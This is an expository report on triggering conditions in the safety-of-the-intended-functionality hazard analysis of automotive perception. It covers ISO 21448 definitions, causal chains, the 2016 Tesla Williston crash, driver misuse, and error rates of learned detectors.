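# Triggering conditions in the hazard analysis of machine-learning perception

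## Hazards that arise without a fault

In road-vehicle safety engineering, a triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that exposes a weakness in a system even though nothing in it has broken. In an invented example, a car's emergency-braking function relies on one forward camera. On a winter afternoon, the car approaches a crossing with the sun a few degrees above the road, and a woman in a pale coat steps off the kerb. Glare washes out that part of the image, the software finds no pedestrian in it, the brakes stay off, and the car hits her. Engineers later test the camera, computer and brakes and find each within specification. They also find that the software ran exactly as released.

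ISO 26262, the older of the two main safety standards for automotive electronics, deals with parts that break and programs that contain bugs, so it offers little help with hazards that arise without a fault. The newer standard, ISO 21448, covers these hazards and is the source of the term "triggering condition".

### Hazard, risk and hazardous event

Both standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and share a few terms. Harm means physical injury to people. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) traces that source to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. In the invented case, the hazardous behaviour is the absence of braking, and the hazard is the possible collision. The camera's trouble with glare is an earlier cause in the chain.

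Not braking does no harm on an empty road, so engineers use the term "hazardous event" for a hazard that coincides with a situation in which it can hurt someone, such as a person standing in the car's path. ISO 26262 defines the term roughly this way. ISO 21448 only depicts it in diagrams, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out. Neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", although ISO 21448 uses the phrase constantly. Its readers therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as the vehicle's behaviour and what counts as its circumstances.

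Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the procedure in ISO 26262 for finding and ranking hazardous events. A team works out how each function could misbehave at the vehicle level and combines each hazard with driving situations. It then rates each combination by how severe the injuries would be (severity), how often the situation occurs (exposure), and how likely the people involved are to avert the harm (controllability). These ratings determine how rigorous the development must be. The team also writes a safety goal for each hazard, for instance that the car must not brake hard without cause.

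### Two standards for two kinds of cause

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour. It defines a malfunction as a failure or a departure from the design intent. The braking function in the invented case carried out its design intent perfectly, so it did not malfunction in this sense. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard's approach assumes a system that carries out its design intent perfectly will be safe. ISO acknowledges the same assumption in its introduction to ISO 21448.

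ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. To include these hazards, ISO replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" in the older definition of a hazard, but did not change the definition of risk. A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, as when developers never listed an uncommon road sign and the system cannot process it. It can also be a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as a sensor's range or a detector's weakness in glare.

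ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a short guide from an industry association for testing standards, gives a damaged camera sensor as an example of a problem covered by ISO 26262. Glare in an undamaged camera falls under ISO 21448. ISO acknowledges that the weakness in glare could be called a systematic design fault, but it has a separate standard because the countermeasures differ. For example, replacing the camera fixes a cracked lens but does not prevent glare.

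ISO's introduction includes a table that assigns the causes of hazardous events to standards. In abridged form:

| Cause of hazardous events | Standards that cover it |
|---|---|
| Faults of electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies | ISO 21448 |
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Poor design of the interface with the driver | ISO 21448; European Statement of Principles |
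| The technology itself (a laser beam that injures an eye) | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448; ISO 26262 |
| Attacks on security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | ISO 21448; ISO 20077; ISO 26262; IEC 61508 |
| Surroundings (other road users, weather, electromagnetic interference) | ISO 21448; ISO 26262; several standards on interference |

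The last row shows why some causes appear under both standards. Electromagnetic interference can make a circuit malfunction, while low sun can prevent even a working circuit from doing its job. AI-based algorithms have their own row and appear only under ISO 21448. ISO has since added a specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO 21448 covers only some of the hazards that arise without a fault. It applies where safety depends on situational awareness that the vehicle builds from complex sensors and algorithms. This includes emergency braking and driving automation from level 1 (the system either steers or controls speed, with a driver in charge) to level 5 (the system drives everywhere). The standard excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse of a feature, and established functions such as airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

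### What a learned detector puts out

The systems in this report find pedestrians with a learned object detector, a neural network whose numerical parameters developers set by training it on labelled examples. Its input may be a camera image, which is a grid of colour values, or a LiDAR point cloud, which is a set of three-dimensional points that a laser scanner obtains by timing reflected pulses. The network converts this input into many candidate boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence. The confidence is usually a number between 0 and 1, but it need not be a true probability. Software then typically discards the boxes below a confidence threshold and merges those that overlap heavily. The software that plans the braking works from the resulting list of objects.

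Engineers score a detector by comparing its boxes with ground truth, which is usually a set of boxes drawn by human annotators. A real object with no matching box counts as a false negative, and a box that matches no real object counts as a false positive. Raising the confidence threshold removes false positives but adds false negatives, so a developer cannot eliminate both by adjusting it.

False negatives and false positives can both be dangerous. Missing the pedestrian in the glare is a false negative. ISO gives an example of a false positive, in which an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard counts unintended braking as hazardous behaviour because the driver behind may run into the car.

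However, an error in a single image usually matters little. A detector examines many images a second, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, observe that harder braking a moment later can make up for one missed detection. If the detector keeps missing the same obstacle during the approach, eventually no amount of braking is enough. Whether a detector's errors lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle therefore depends on how they follow one another in time, which a simple count of missed objects does not capture.

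### Scenes, scenarios and the four areas

ISO 21448 describes the world outside the vehicle in scenes and scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, the light, everyone present and the relationships among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over a period of time, together with the actions and events that connect them. For example, the woman at the kerb with the sun behind her is a scene, and the approach, her step into the road and the collision make a scenario. According to a note in the standard, a complete and correct scene exists only in simulation. On the road, the vehicle has an incomplete and possibly wrong projection of it.

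The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer has specified the automation, such as certain road types, in daylight, below a certain speed. A level 5 system has no such limits. If the ODD of the car in the example includes clear winter afternoons, it includes low sun, and the manufacturer cannot dismiss the collision as use outside the specified conditions.

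ISO sorts scenarios by two questions: whether the developers know of them, and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting four areas:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

SOTIF work aims to shrink areas 2 and 3. Engineers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios in area 2 and change the function where the risk is too high. The hazardous scenarios in area 3 are still unknown, so engineers must search for them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety argument for a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a learned component, includes a simplified version of the process in which every unknown hazardous scenario that testing uncovers becomes a known one. A successful search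 therefore enlarges area 2 before engineers can reduce it. For example, the scenario of the pedestrian in low sun is in area 3 until a test driver encounters it or an analyst thinks of it. It then moves to area 2, and to area 1 if the developers add a radar that reliably detects the pedestrian.

The size of each area in the picture represents the number of scenarios in it and has no fixed relation to the risk they pose. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) repeats the standard's warning against confusing the two. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its consequences are, so removing fifty rare scenarios may reduce risk less than removing a single common one.

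### The order of work

Clauses 5 to 13 of ISO 21448 describe the required activities roughly in the order a development team would follow, with loops back to the start.

Clause 5 calls for a specification and design that cover the ODD, the use cases, the vehicle's driving rules, and the architecture and its known limits. Under clause 6, the team identifies and evaluates hazards, and Betschinske and colleagues note that this analysis explicitly extends beyond the ODD. The team stops analysing a hazardous behaviour if each of its hazards is harmless or generally controllable. For the remaining behaviours, it sets acceptance criteria, which are the levels of risk it will tolerate.

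An annex to the standard shows how such a criterion can be derived for unintended braking. An emergency braking system should not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance that all vehicles in a market cover in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year gives the mean distance between collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, the system may brake without cause at most once every 3 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues call this benchmark conservative in one respect, since not every unintended braking ends in a collision, and lenient in another, since emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision counted in it.

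According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, clause 6 concerns the effects of hazardous behaviour regardless of cause, and clause 7 concerns the causes. Under clause 7, the team looks for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them, and judges whether the system's response is acceptable. The team would first record a triggering condition such as "low sun ahead" at this stage.

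Estimating the risk then requires two frequencies, which the standard treats separately: how often the triggering condition occurs, and how often the vehicle is in a scenario where the hazard can do harm. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the standard also requires attention to the statistical dependence between the two. On a winter morning, low sun may well coincide with children on their way to school, and multiplying the two frequencies would then understate the risk.

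If the risk is too high, clause 8 applies. The team can improve the system (the added radar), restrict the function (a lower maximum speed), hand control back to the driver, or make foreseeable misuse less likely. Any such change alters the specification, and the process returns to clause 5.

Once the team expects the function to be safe enough, it plans how to demonstrate this under clause 9. Under clause 10, it tests known scenarios, first on sensing, planning and actuation separately and then on the integrated system. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, and the team must show with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk from them meets the acceptance criteria. Recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long tests with a fleet. Under clause 12, reviewers examine all the evidence and recommend for or against release.

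Clause 13 covers the period after the sale. The manufacturer must set up a monitoring process before release, because drivers may meet triggering conditions that no analyst listed, and traffic rules and surroundings change. Under the standard, most of the work should still be complete by release. Koopman and Widen read the standard as presuming that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment, which is a strong presumption on open roads.

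### Editions

ISO first issued the guidance in January 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) dealt mainly with emergency braking and with driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, and ISO warned that higher levels might need additional measures. In June 2022, ISO replaced it with the full standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which grew from 54 pages to 181. ISO extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions and added the clause on operation.

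A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the revision to 14 October 2025 in its project entry, *Road vehicles*. The ISO draft keeps the title *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* and entered working-draft study, an early stage, on 3 July 2026. The scope statement in its catalogue entry still matches the 2022 wording. ISO is also revising the vocabulary of ISO 26262, from which ISO 21448 takes its definitions of risk and unreasonable risk. That revision, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, was at the working-draft stage in March 2026. The 2022 definitions remain in use until the new editions appear.

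## What counts as a triggering condition

In the 2022 edition of the standard, ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator for a subsequent system ...". The reaction must contribute either to hazardous vehicle behaviour or to the system's inability to prevent, or detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse by the driver.

A "condition of a scenario" can be almost anything in a scene. ISO allows a scene to include the weather, the light and other road users, as well as aspects of the car itself, such as its tyre pressure, its occupants and even failed parts. A triggering condition may therefore be inside the vehicle.

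The word "initiator" makes the definition causal. A red van parked beside the crossing is a triggering condition only if it contributed to the missed detection. ISO adds that several conditions can build up gradually, so the trigger may not occur at a single moment. For example, dusk, then drizzle, then a smeared windscreen could together cause the detector to miss a cyclist it would have found under any one of these conditions alone.

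"System reaction" must also include inaction, since a car that fails to brake behaves hazardously. A triggering condition does not have to be sufficient for the hazardous behaviour, because the reaction need only "contribute" to it.

ISO illustrates the definition with the emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, and the insufficiency is the perception's poor accuracy. ISO does not specify the circumstance, which might be the sign's angle, its reflectivity or its position over the crest of a hill. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, repeats the example without the explanation, so a reader could think the trigger is the sign, the misidentification or the braking itself. The entry also describes the reaction as leading to a hazardous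 event rather than to hazardous behaviour, which comes one step earlier, and it omits misuse.

### From event to condition

In its 2019 specification, ISO used the term "triggering events" instead. Clause 7, "Identification and Evaluation of triggering events", had separate parts for algorithms and for sensors and actuators. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) still uses that version. It gives poor weather and poor-quality reflections as causes of triggering events, and notes that these produce errors only if the perception system has a corresponding functional insufficiency. The idea that a weakness causes errors only under certain outside circumstances therefore predates the current term.

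The draft that ISO put to a vote in January 2021 already used "triggering condition". In the foreword to the final text, ISO explains only that it reworked the definitions to clarify the hazard model. "Condition" fits better than the older word, "event", because the standard defines an event as an occurrence at a point in time, such as a tree falling 50 metres ahead, whereas fog and low sun last for minutes or hours.

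In ISO's draft, triggering conditions were necessary for hazardous behaviour "in many instances". ISO dropped that qualification in the 2022 edition, which defines a triggering condition as initiating the hazardous behaviour. This makes some triggering conditions trivial. If developers specify too short a following distance for adaptive cruise control, the car follows too closely on every trip, and the triggering condition is the presence of a vehicle ahead.

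The ISO standard covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, but its definition of a triggering condition doesn't depend on a public road. For example, *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies the concept to a self-driving sweeping vehicle.

### The causal chain

The standard places the triggering condition at the start of a chain that ends in harm. For the pedestrian in low sun, the chain runs as follows:

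1. **Triggering condition:** The sun is low behind a pedestrian in a pale coat.
2. **Functional insufficiency:** The detector cannot separate a pale figure from glare. It has had this weakness since the car left the factory, without consequence on cloudy days.
3. **Output insufficiency:** The detector passes on a list of objects that lacks the pedestrian.
4. **Hazardous behaviour:** The car does not brake.
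5. **Hazardous event:** The car fails to brake while the pedestrian is in its path.
6. **Harm:** Neither she nor the driver averts the collision, and she is injured.

An output insufficiency belongs to one element, such as a camera with its detector. If an analyst treats the vehicle as a single unit, step 3 does not apply and the activated insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour.

Whether one element's wrong output is enough to cause hazardous behaviour depends on the architecture. With a single camera, the weakness in glare is what ISO calls a single-point functional insufficiency, because it leads directly to hazardous behaviour. If the developers add a radar that can start the braking by itself, the camera's weakness becomes a multiple-point functional insufficiency, because low sun then causes hazardous behaviour only if something also makes the radar miss the pedestrian.

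The pedestrian's presence and the driver's failure to intervene are necessary for the harm, but ISO classes them as contributing factors rather than its source.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima refine step 3 in their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM). They replace the single wrong output with a hazardous error sequence, a run of errors over time that is bad enough to cause hazardous behaviour. Engineers can describe a class of these sequences by a pattern, such as the total time the detector misses an obstacle during the approach, whether in one gap or several. A sequence of perception errors may also cause errors in predicting how other road users will move, and then in planning, before the vehicle does anything wrong.

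### One system's trigger is another's ordinary weather

A condition counts as a triggering condition only in relation to a particular system and a hazardous behaviour, because the system that links the condition to the behaviour differs from car to car.

The same condition can affect sensors differently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reports that raindrops can block a camera's view and that rain reduces the range and point density of LiDAR, but that radar is highly resilient to bad weather. However, highly reflective surroundings return radar signals by several paths and create ghost objects, which the detector may report on a dry, bright day when a camera works well.

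The same rain can also be a triggering condition for one system but not for another with the same camera and network. Suppose the rain lowers the detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.7. If the confidence threshold is 0.5, the pedestrian stays on the object list and the rain has triggered nothing. If the threshold is 0.8, the software discards her bounding box.

Xing and colleagues also count an environmental factor as a triggering condition only if it leads to both a perception error and a hazard for the system. Many experiments show that environmental factors degrade perception, but a somewhat worse image often has no serious consequence because the rest of the vehicle can tolerate some error.

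The analysis therefore has to distinguish what is suspected from what has been established. ISO uses "potential triggering condition" when nobody has yet established that a condition can start the reaction, and "potential functional insufficiency" for a suspected weakness. In the 2021 draft, the title of clause 7 applied "potential" only to the insufficiencies, but the final title applies it to triggering conditions as well.

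Xing and colleagues identified 87 triggering conditions for their vehicle and tested 20 in the field, of which eight triggered risky behaviour. In ISO's terms, the 67 untested conditions are still potential triggering conditions. The 12 that caused no risky behaviour are harder to classify, since heavier rain or a more distant target might have given another result. The rate of eight in 20 can't be applied to the other 67 unless the team chose its 20 at random.

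### The missed object as part of the condition

Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions that results in a hazardously wrong output. Engineers often shorten this to one or two words, such as "low sun" or "heavy rain". For a false negative, the combination includes both the object that the detector misses and whatever makes it harder to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. The object is included because a false negative can occur only when there is something to detect.

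They offer this as an account of ISO's model, and the two are closer than the singular "condition" in the definition suggests. ISO accepts that several conditions may act together, and its notes on misuse describe a triggering condition that consists of the misuse plus other conditions of the scenario. But ISO does not require the missed object to be on the list.

STEAM then sorts scenario conditions by two properties: whether they affect the system's input, and whether they influence how hazardous behaviour turns into harm. The input includes sensor data, stored maps and messages from other vehicles or the roadside. For a camera-based system that fails to brake, the classes look like this:

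| | Affects the input | Does not affect the input |
|---|---|---|
| Influences the harm | An obstacle in the lane | Road friction |
| Does not influence the harm | The obstacle's colour | The music playing in the other car |

The music is an invented example of the conditions that analysts can ignore. A triggering condition must affect the input, so road friction does not count here, although a slippery road makes the collision worse. Affecting the input is not enough, because the colour of the obstacle changes the image every time and may still have nothing to do with a particular miss.

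The obstacle is part of what the detector misses and also part of what makes the failure to brake dangerous, so an analyst can mistakenly count it twice. Suppose the sun is low for 2% of driving time, a pedestrian is ahead for 1%, and the two are independent. They coincide for 0.02% of the time. If the analyst records "pedestrian in low sun" as the triggering condition, with a frequency of 0.02%, and then multiplies by the 1% for a pedestrian in the path, the result is 0.0002%, a hundred times too low. The label "low sun" avoids this error but omits the pedestrian the detector missed. Either convention works if the team states which one it uses.

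### The Tesla crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway hit a semitrailer that was turning left across its lanes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described it in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, and the driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof, and the driver died.

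The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, ran its own investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) describes a clear day, a dry road and a trailer that should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, a car travels about 230 metres in that time.

Xing and colleagues use the crash to illustrate their method, which divides perception into stages and is used to find the stage that a condition disturbs. They name the white trailer against a brightly lit sky as the source of the trigger. In their analysis, it disturbs feature extraction, the stage in which the algorithm picks out edges, textures and shapes, and causes a false negative. Tesla had given much the same explanation after the crash.

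In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cites the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributes to overreliance on the automation. The statement does not mention the sky, and Electronic Design, a trade magazine, notes that the NTSB did not speculate about why the car failed to spot the trailer. But according to EHS Today, the NTSB did determine that Tesla's automation could not identify a truck crossing the car's path and was not designed to.

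According to NHTSA, Tesla had designed the emergency braking to prevent front-to-rear collisions, and it braked only if the camera and radar identified the same target. The camera's chip classified vehicles using a large dataset of rear views, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The designers had meant the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked about their systems reported having designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016.

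The two accounts give different chains:

| Step | Xing and colleagues | Federal investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | White trailer against a bright sky | Vehicle crossing the car's path |
| Functional insufficiency | Performance insufficiency in feature extraction | Insufficiency of specification: no requirement to detect crossing vehicles |
| Output insufficiency | Camera does not recognise the trailer | No target on which camera and radar agree |
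| Hazardous behaviour | No braking | No braking |
| Hazardous event | No braking with a trailer across the lane | No braking with a trailer across the lane |
| Harm | Death of the driver | Death of the driver |

The right-hand column translates the investigators' findings into ISO's vocabulary, which came later. This column is the better supported of the two. Even if the camera had recognised the trailer perfectly, the car probably would not have braked, because the radar was unlikely to confirm a crossing target. In NHTSA's track tests, which offer a rough check, a Tesla and a Mercedes both failed to respond effectively to an artificial vehicle that crossed or turned across their path, so the failure can apparently happen without a white trailer.

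A later crash, described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, suggests the same. A Tesla Model 3 hit a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 a.m. in March 2019, when the sky is unlikely to have been bright. The car was newer than the one in the 2016 crash, which limits the comparison. The contrast with the sky may still have contributed to the 2016 crash, but no investigator showed that it did.

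The remedy depends on which column the insufficiency falls under. For a performance insufficiency in feature extraction, the developers need a better camera or more training images of pale vehicles against bright skies. If the specification is insufficient, they have to add crossing traffic to the requirements or keep the function off roads where it occurs.

NHTSA found no defect and no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed. Under ISO 21448, the design itself may still be insufficient. Braking only for rear-end collisions was arguably a reasonable specification in 2016, when the whole industry used it. If so, the insufficiency lies in the design of the vehicle as a whole. According to NHTSA, drivers could activate Autopilot on any type of road, so on a highway with crossings the driver was the only safeguard against a truck pulling out.

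Specifications have changed since then. Automotive Fleet reports that in tests by AAA, the American motoring association, emergency braking on four 2026-model cars prevented collisions in standardised intersection scenarios. But three of the four failed to avoid a crash when another vehicle turned into their path. If their makers now require the systems to handle turning vehicles, a miss that counted as an insufficiency of specification in 2016 would be a performance insufficiency today.

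### Misuse by the driver

The Williston driver was not watching the road, although Tesla had told drivers to watch it. Whether such misuse can be a triggering condition depends on its causal role, and ISO distinguishes two kinds of misuse.

Direct misuse can cause hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a driver switches on a highway function in a city, and the car does not detect or react to a stop sign. ISO treats foreseeable direct misuse as a potential triggering condition, and as an actual one once its effect is established. The misuse can be unintentional, as in the example in ISO's 2021 draft of a user who opens a door and blocks a sensor's view.

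Indirect misuse makes a system's hazardous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse, but doesn't cause the behaviour. Examples are a driver who falls asleep while a level 2 system is steering and a passenger who takes off the seat belt. Neither is a triggering condition, because the system would have behaved the same way with an alert driver and a belted passenger.

The driver's inattention at Williston was therefore indirect misuse. It is less clear whether using Autopilot on that road was also direct misuse. The owner's manual restricted the steering function to "highways and limited-access roads", and the road was a highway, but it had an uncontrolled intersection.

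The second half of ISO's definition matters when a car has a separate function that checks whether the driver is attentive, because that function can have its own triggering conditions. ISO describes a level 2 car in which one triggering condition sends the car on a wrong trajectory, while another prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. In that example, harm requires both conditions and the inattentive driver.

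Tesla monitored drivers' attention through the steering wheel. According to NHTSA, the system began warning drivers after a hands-off period whose length depended on the type of road, speed, curvature and traffic. The NTSB concluded that the design let drivers disengage for long periods. In ISO's terms, the road and traffic conditions in which the system allowed long hands-off periods could count as the triggering condition for this second weakness.

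In 2017, Crowe reported in *The Robot Report*, NHTSA considered that Tesla's evaluation of driver misuse appeared to have addressed the unreasonable risk. In a later investigation, NHTSA found Autopilot's controls and warnings insufficient in certain circumstances, and Tesla recalled all vehicles equipped with the system.

The standard excludes deliberate abuse, such as the 2021 draft's example of a driver who attaches a fake hand to the steering wheel to deceive the monitoring. Inputs that an attacker designs to fool a detector raise a related question, which belongs in the discussion of the peculiarities of learned components.

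### Leaves on the lens and sensors out of line

A wet leaf sticks to the lens of a forward camera and covers part of the view. The camera still works as specified, so it has no fault in the sense of ISO 26262. The leaf is a triggering condition if the detector then misses a pedestrian and the car fails to brake. The insufficiency could be in performance, because the camera cannot see past the leaf, or in specification, because nobody required the system to detect a blocked lens. But if grit under the leaf scratches the glass, the camera itself has changed, and the scratch is a fault.

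Possenti and colleagues sort such cases by root cause, assigning weather, glare, and dirt or ice on a sensor to ISO 21448, and defects of hardware, calibration and sensor software to ISO 26262. But they call all of these "faults", as is common in perception research, so readers used to the standards' terms have to translate the word.

On their scheme, a sensor that ageing has pushed out of alignment has a calibration fault. That is right if the sensor has left its specified tolerance, but sensors also drift within tolerance. Suppose that the developers allow a LiDAR to be off by up to 0.5 degrees over the life of the car:

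- At 1.2 degrees, the sensor is outside its specification. This is a fault, and ISO 26262 applies.
- At 0.3 degrees, the sensor meets its specification. If the detector misplaces a cyclist because of the drift and the car then behaves hazardously, the detector has a performance insufficiency and the drift is the triggering condition.
- If nobody specified a tolerance, the specification itself is insufficient.

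The physical cause is the same in every case, so an analyst cannot classify a misaligned sensor without knowing what the developers specified.

Faults and triggering conditions can also act together. Possenti and colleagues call simultaneous causes that interact "synergistic" faults, and an ageing LiDAR in fog would plausibly be an example. Since ISO lets a scene include failed parts of the vehicle, a fault in one system can also be a condition for another. A broken headlight is a fault in the lighting, and the dark road that results is a condition for the camera. Both standards then apply to the same collision, each covering a different part of the causal chain.

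### A wrong label in the test data

Analysts who look for triggering conditions in recorded data usually start from cases where the detector's output disagrees with the annotators' boxes. One such search produced a list of triggering conditions that included an incorrect label. If an annotator labels a shadow as a pedestrian, for example, the detector's correct output of no pedestrian is counted as a false negative.

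A labeling error does not meet the definition of a triggering condition. The label is part of the dataset, not of a road scenario, so it cannot affect a moving car's sensors or initiate a reaction by the system. The error occurred in the scoring. Leaving it on the list would inflate the measured error rate and lead developers to look for a weakness that the detector may not have.

A wrong label in the training data, by contrast, can change the detector. If annotators repeatedly overlook pedestrians in glare, the network may learn to ignore such pedestrians. The labels have then helped create a functional insufficiency, but only a triggering condition, such as low sun behind a real pedestrian, activates it.

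## Triggering conditions of a learned component

Wrong labels can weaken a detector because it learns from labelled images instead of following hand-written rules. If a programmer wrote a pedestrian detector with a rule that rejects any shape more than one metre wide, it would always miss a man under an open umbrella 1.1 metres across. An engineer could find the rule in the code, list the cases it affects and fix it by changing a number. In a neural network, the same weakness has no single location among the millions of parameters. The network may miss the man in one image and find him in the next, and an engineer can learn little about why from the parameters.

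Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that developers also use training data in place of a detailed specification, because nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input. The requirement "Detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden the person may be, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Developers can settle some of this in writing, but the rest depends on the training examples.

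### Burton's causal model

Burton starts from the dependability model of Avizienis and colleagues (2004), a widely used account of how computer systems fail. In that model, a fault can put a system into an erroneous state, and the error can spread until the system no longer does its job. For a learned component, Burton puts an insufficiency of the trained model in place of the fault:

1. **Cause:** The training data or the network's architecture has a limitation. For example, few training images show umbrellas.
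2. **Insufficiency:** The trained model generalises poorly to pedestrians under umbrellas.
3. **Triggering condition:** An input arrives that uncovers the insufficiency.
4. **Error:** The model's output is wrong.
5. **Failure:** Later processing does not compensate for the error sufficiently, and the system acts unsafely.

The "system" in step 5 includes software that checks the model's output, for instance by testing whether the output is plausible or comparing it with a second calculation. The model can therefore make an error without the system failing.

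The main addition to ISO's chain is the first step. Developers have to change the cause of an insufficiency and retrain the network, or catch the errors afterwards, because they generally cannot edit the insufficiency out as a programmer would correct a faulty line of code.

Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract. If an input *i* satisfies assumptions *A* about the surroundings and the vehicle, the output of the system *M* must satisfy guarantees *G*, or *A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))* for every input *i*. Since nobody can check every input, Burton replaces this with a weaker, probabilistic requirement that allows some inputs to fail. Among the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the ODD, the share that satisfies the guarantees must reach a set level.

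### One phrase, many images

In Burton's chain, a triggering condition is an input, such as a single camera image, whereas in ISO 21448 it is a condition of a scenario, which people describe in words. Hawkins (2025) makes a corresponding distinction between two input spaces in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British standards body BSI. The semantic input space describes the environment in which the vehicle must operate safely, and the syntactic input space describes the data that reach the network, including their format and resolution.

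The phrase "pedestrian with umbrella in rain" covers both a child under a transparent umbrella 15 metres away and a man at 60 metres whose black umbrella merges with a dark hedge. Even two consecutive images of the same man differ in the raindrops, the reflections and the tilt of the umbrella. A detector might find the child in every image but the man in only one image out of three. The phrase then describes a triggering condition at the scenario level if the misses contribute to a failure to brake. At the input level, the triggering conditions are the particular images of the man on which the network fails.

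Burton uses both senses. His causal model equates triggering conditions with inputs, while his conclusion describes them as properties of the environment.

Engineers need both the exact failing image and a phrase describing the conditions in it. They can replay the image, but the car will never encounter the same pixels again. They can use the phrase to decide what data to collect and when the car should slow down, but it also covers many images on which the component does not fail. An analyst can raise the share of failures by narrowing the phrase to "black umbrella against a dark background beyond 50 metres", but there may be no wording, however long, that fits all the failing images and no others.

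### A higher error rate

A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so it either makes an error on that image or does not. A scenario-level triggering condition, however, is a description that fits many different images, and nobody knows which of them the car will meet. For a learned component, such a condition therefore usually raises the error rate without making an error certain. The analysis compares *P(error | condition)*, the probability of an error when the condition holds, with *P(error | no condition)*, the probability when it does not.

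In an invented test, a detector processes 10,000 images, each with one pedestrian:

| | Images | Missed pedestrians | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in rain | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| All other images | 9,500 | 190 | 2% |

The learned detector misses 12% of pedestrians with umbrellas, six times the rate for other pedestrians. The oversized-umbrella rule in the programmed detector would result in a miss rate of 100%.

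*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) joins triggering conditions and performance limitations in a Bayesian network, a graph that links variables by conditional probabilities. It gives higher rates of false positives and false negatives as examples of performance limitations.

ISO's definition of a triggering condition sets no minimum difference between the two rates. The ratio alone is a poor guide, since a rise from 0.001% to 0.006% is also sixfold and may not matter. A performance target helps show whether the difference matters. If the vehicle can tolerate 5% missed images, 12% is too high, but a condition that raises the rate from 2% to 4% leaves the detector within its target. If the rates were 12% and 11%, the detector would fail to meet the target with or without umbrellas, and umbrellas would add only one percentage point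 to the rate.

Some developers directly limit how much a module's accuracy may differ between conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives example requirements for a learned module that decides whether a car is inside its ODD. The module must be at least 99% accurate in nominal conditions, and its accuracy may not differ by more than 2% between dry and wet roads. If the 2% means percentage points, a module with a 1% error rate on dry roads may have a 3% error rate on wet roads, which is three times as high. The example is a proof of concept, and its figures do not come from an estimate of the resulting risk.

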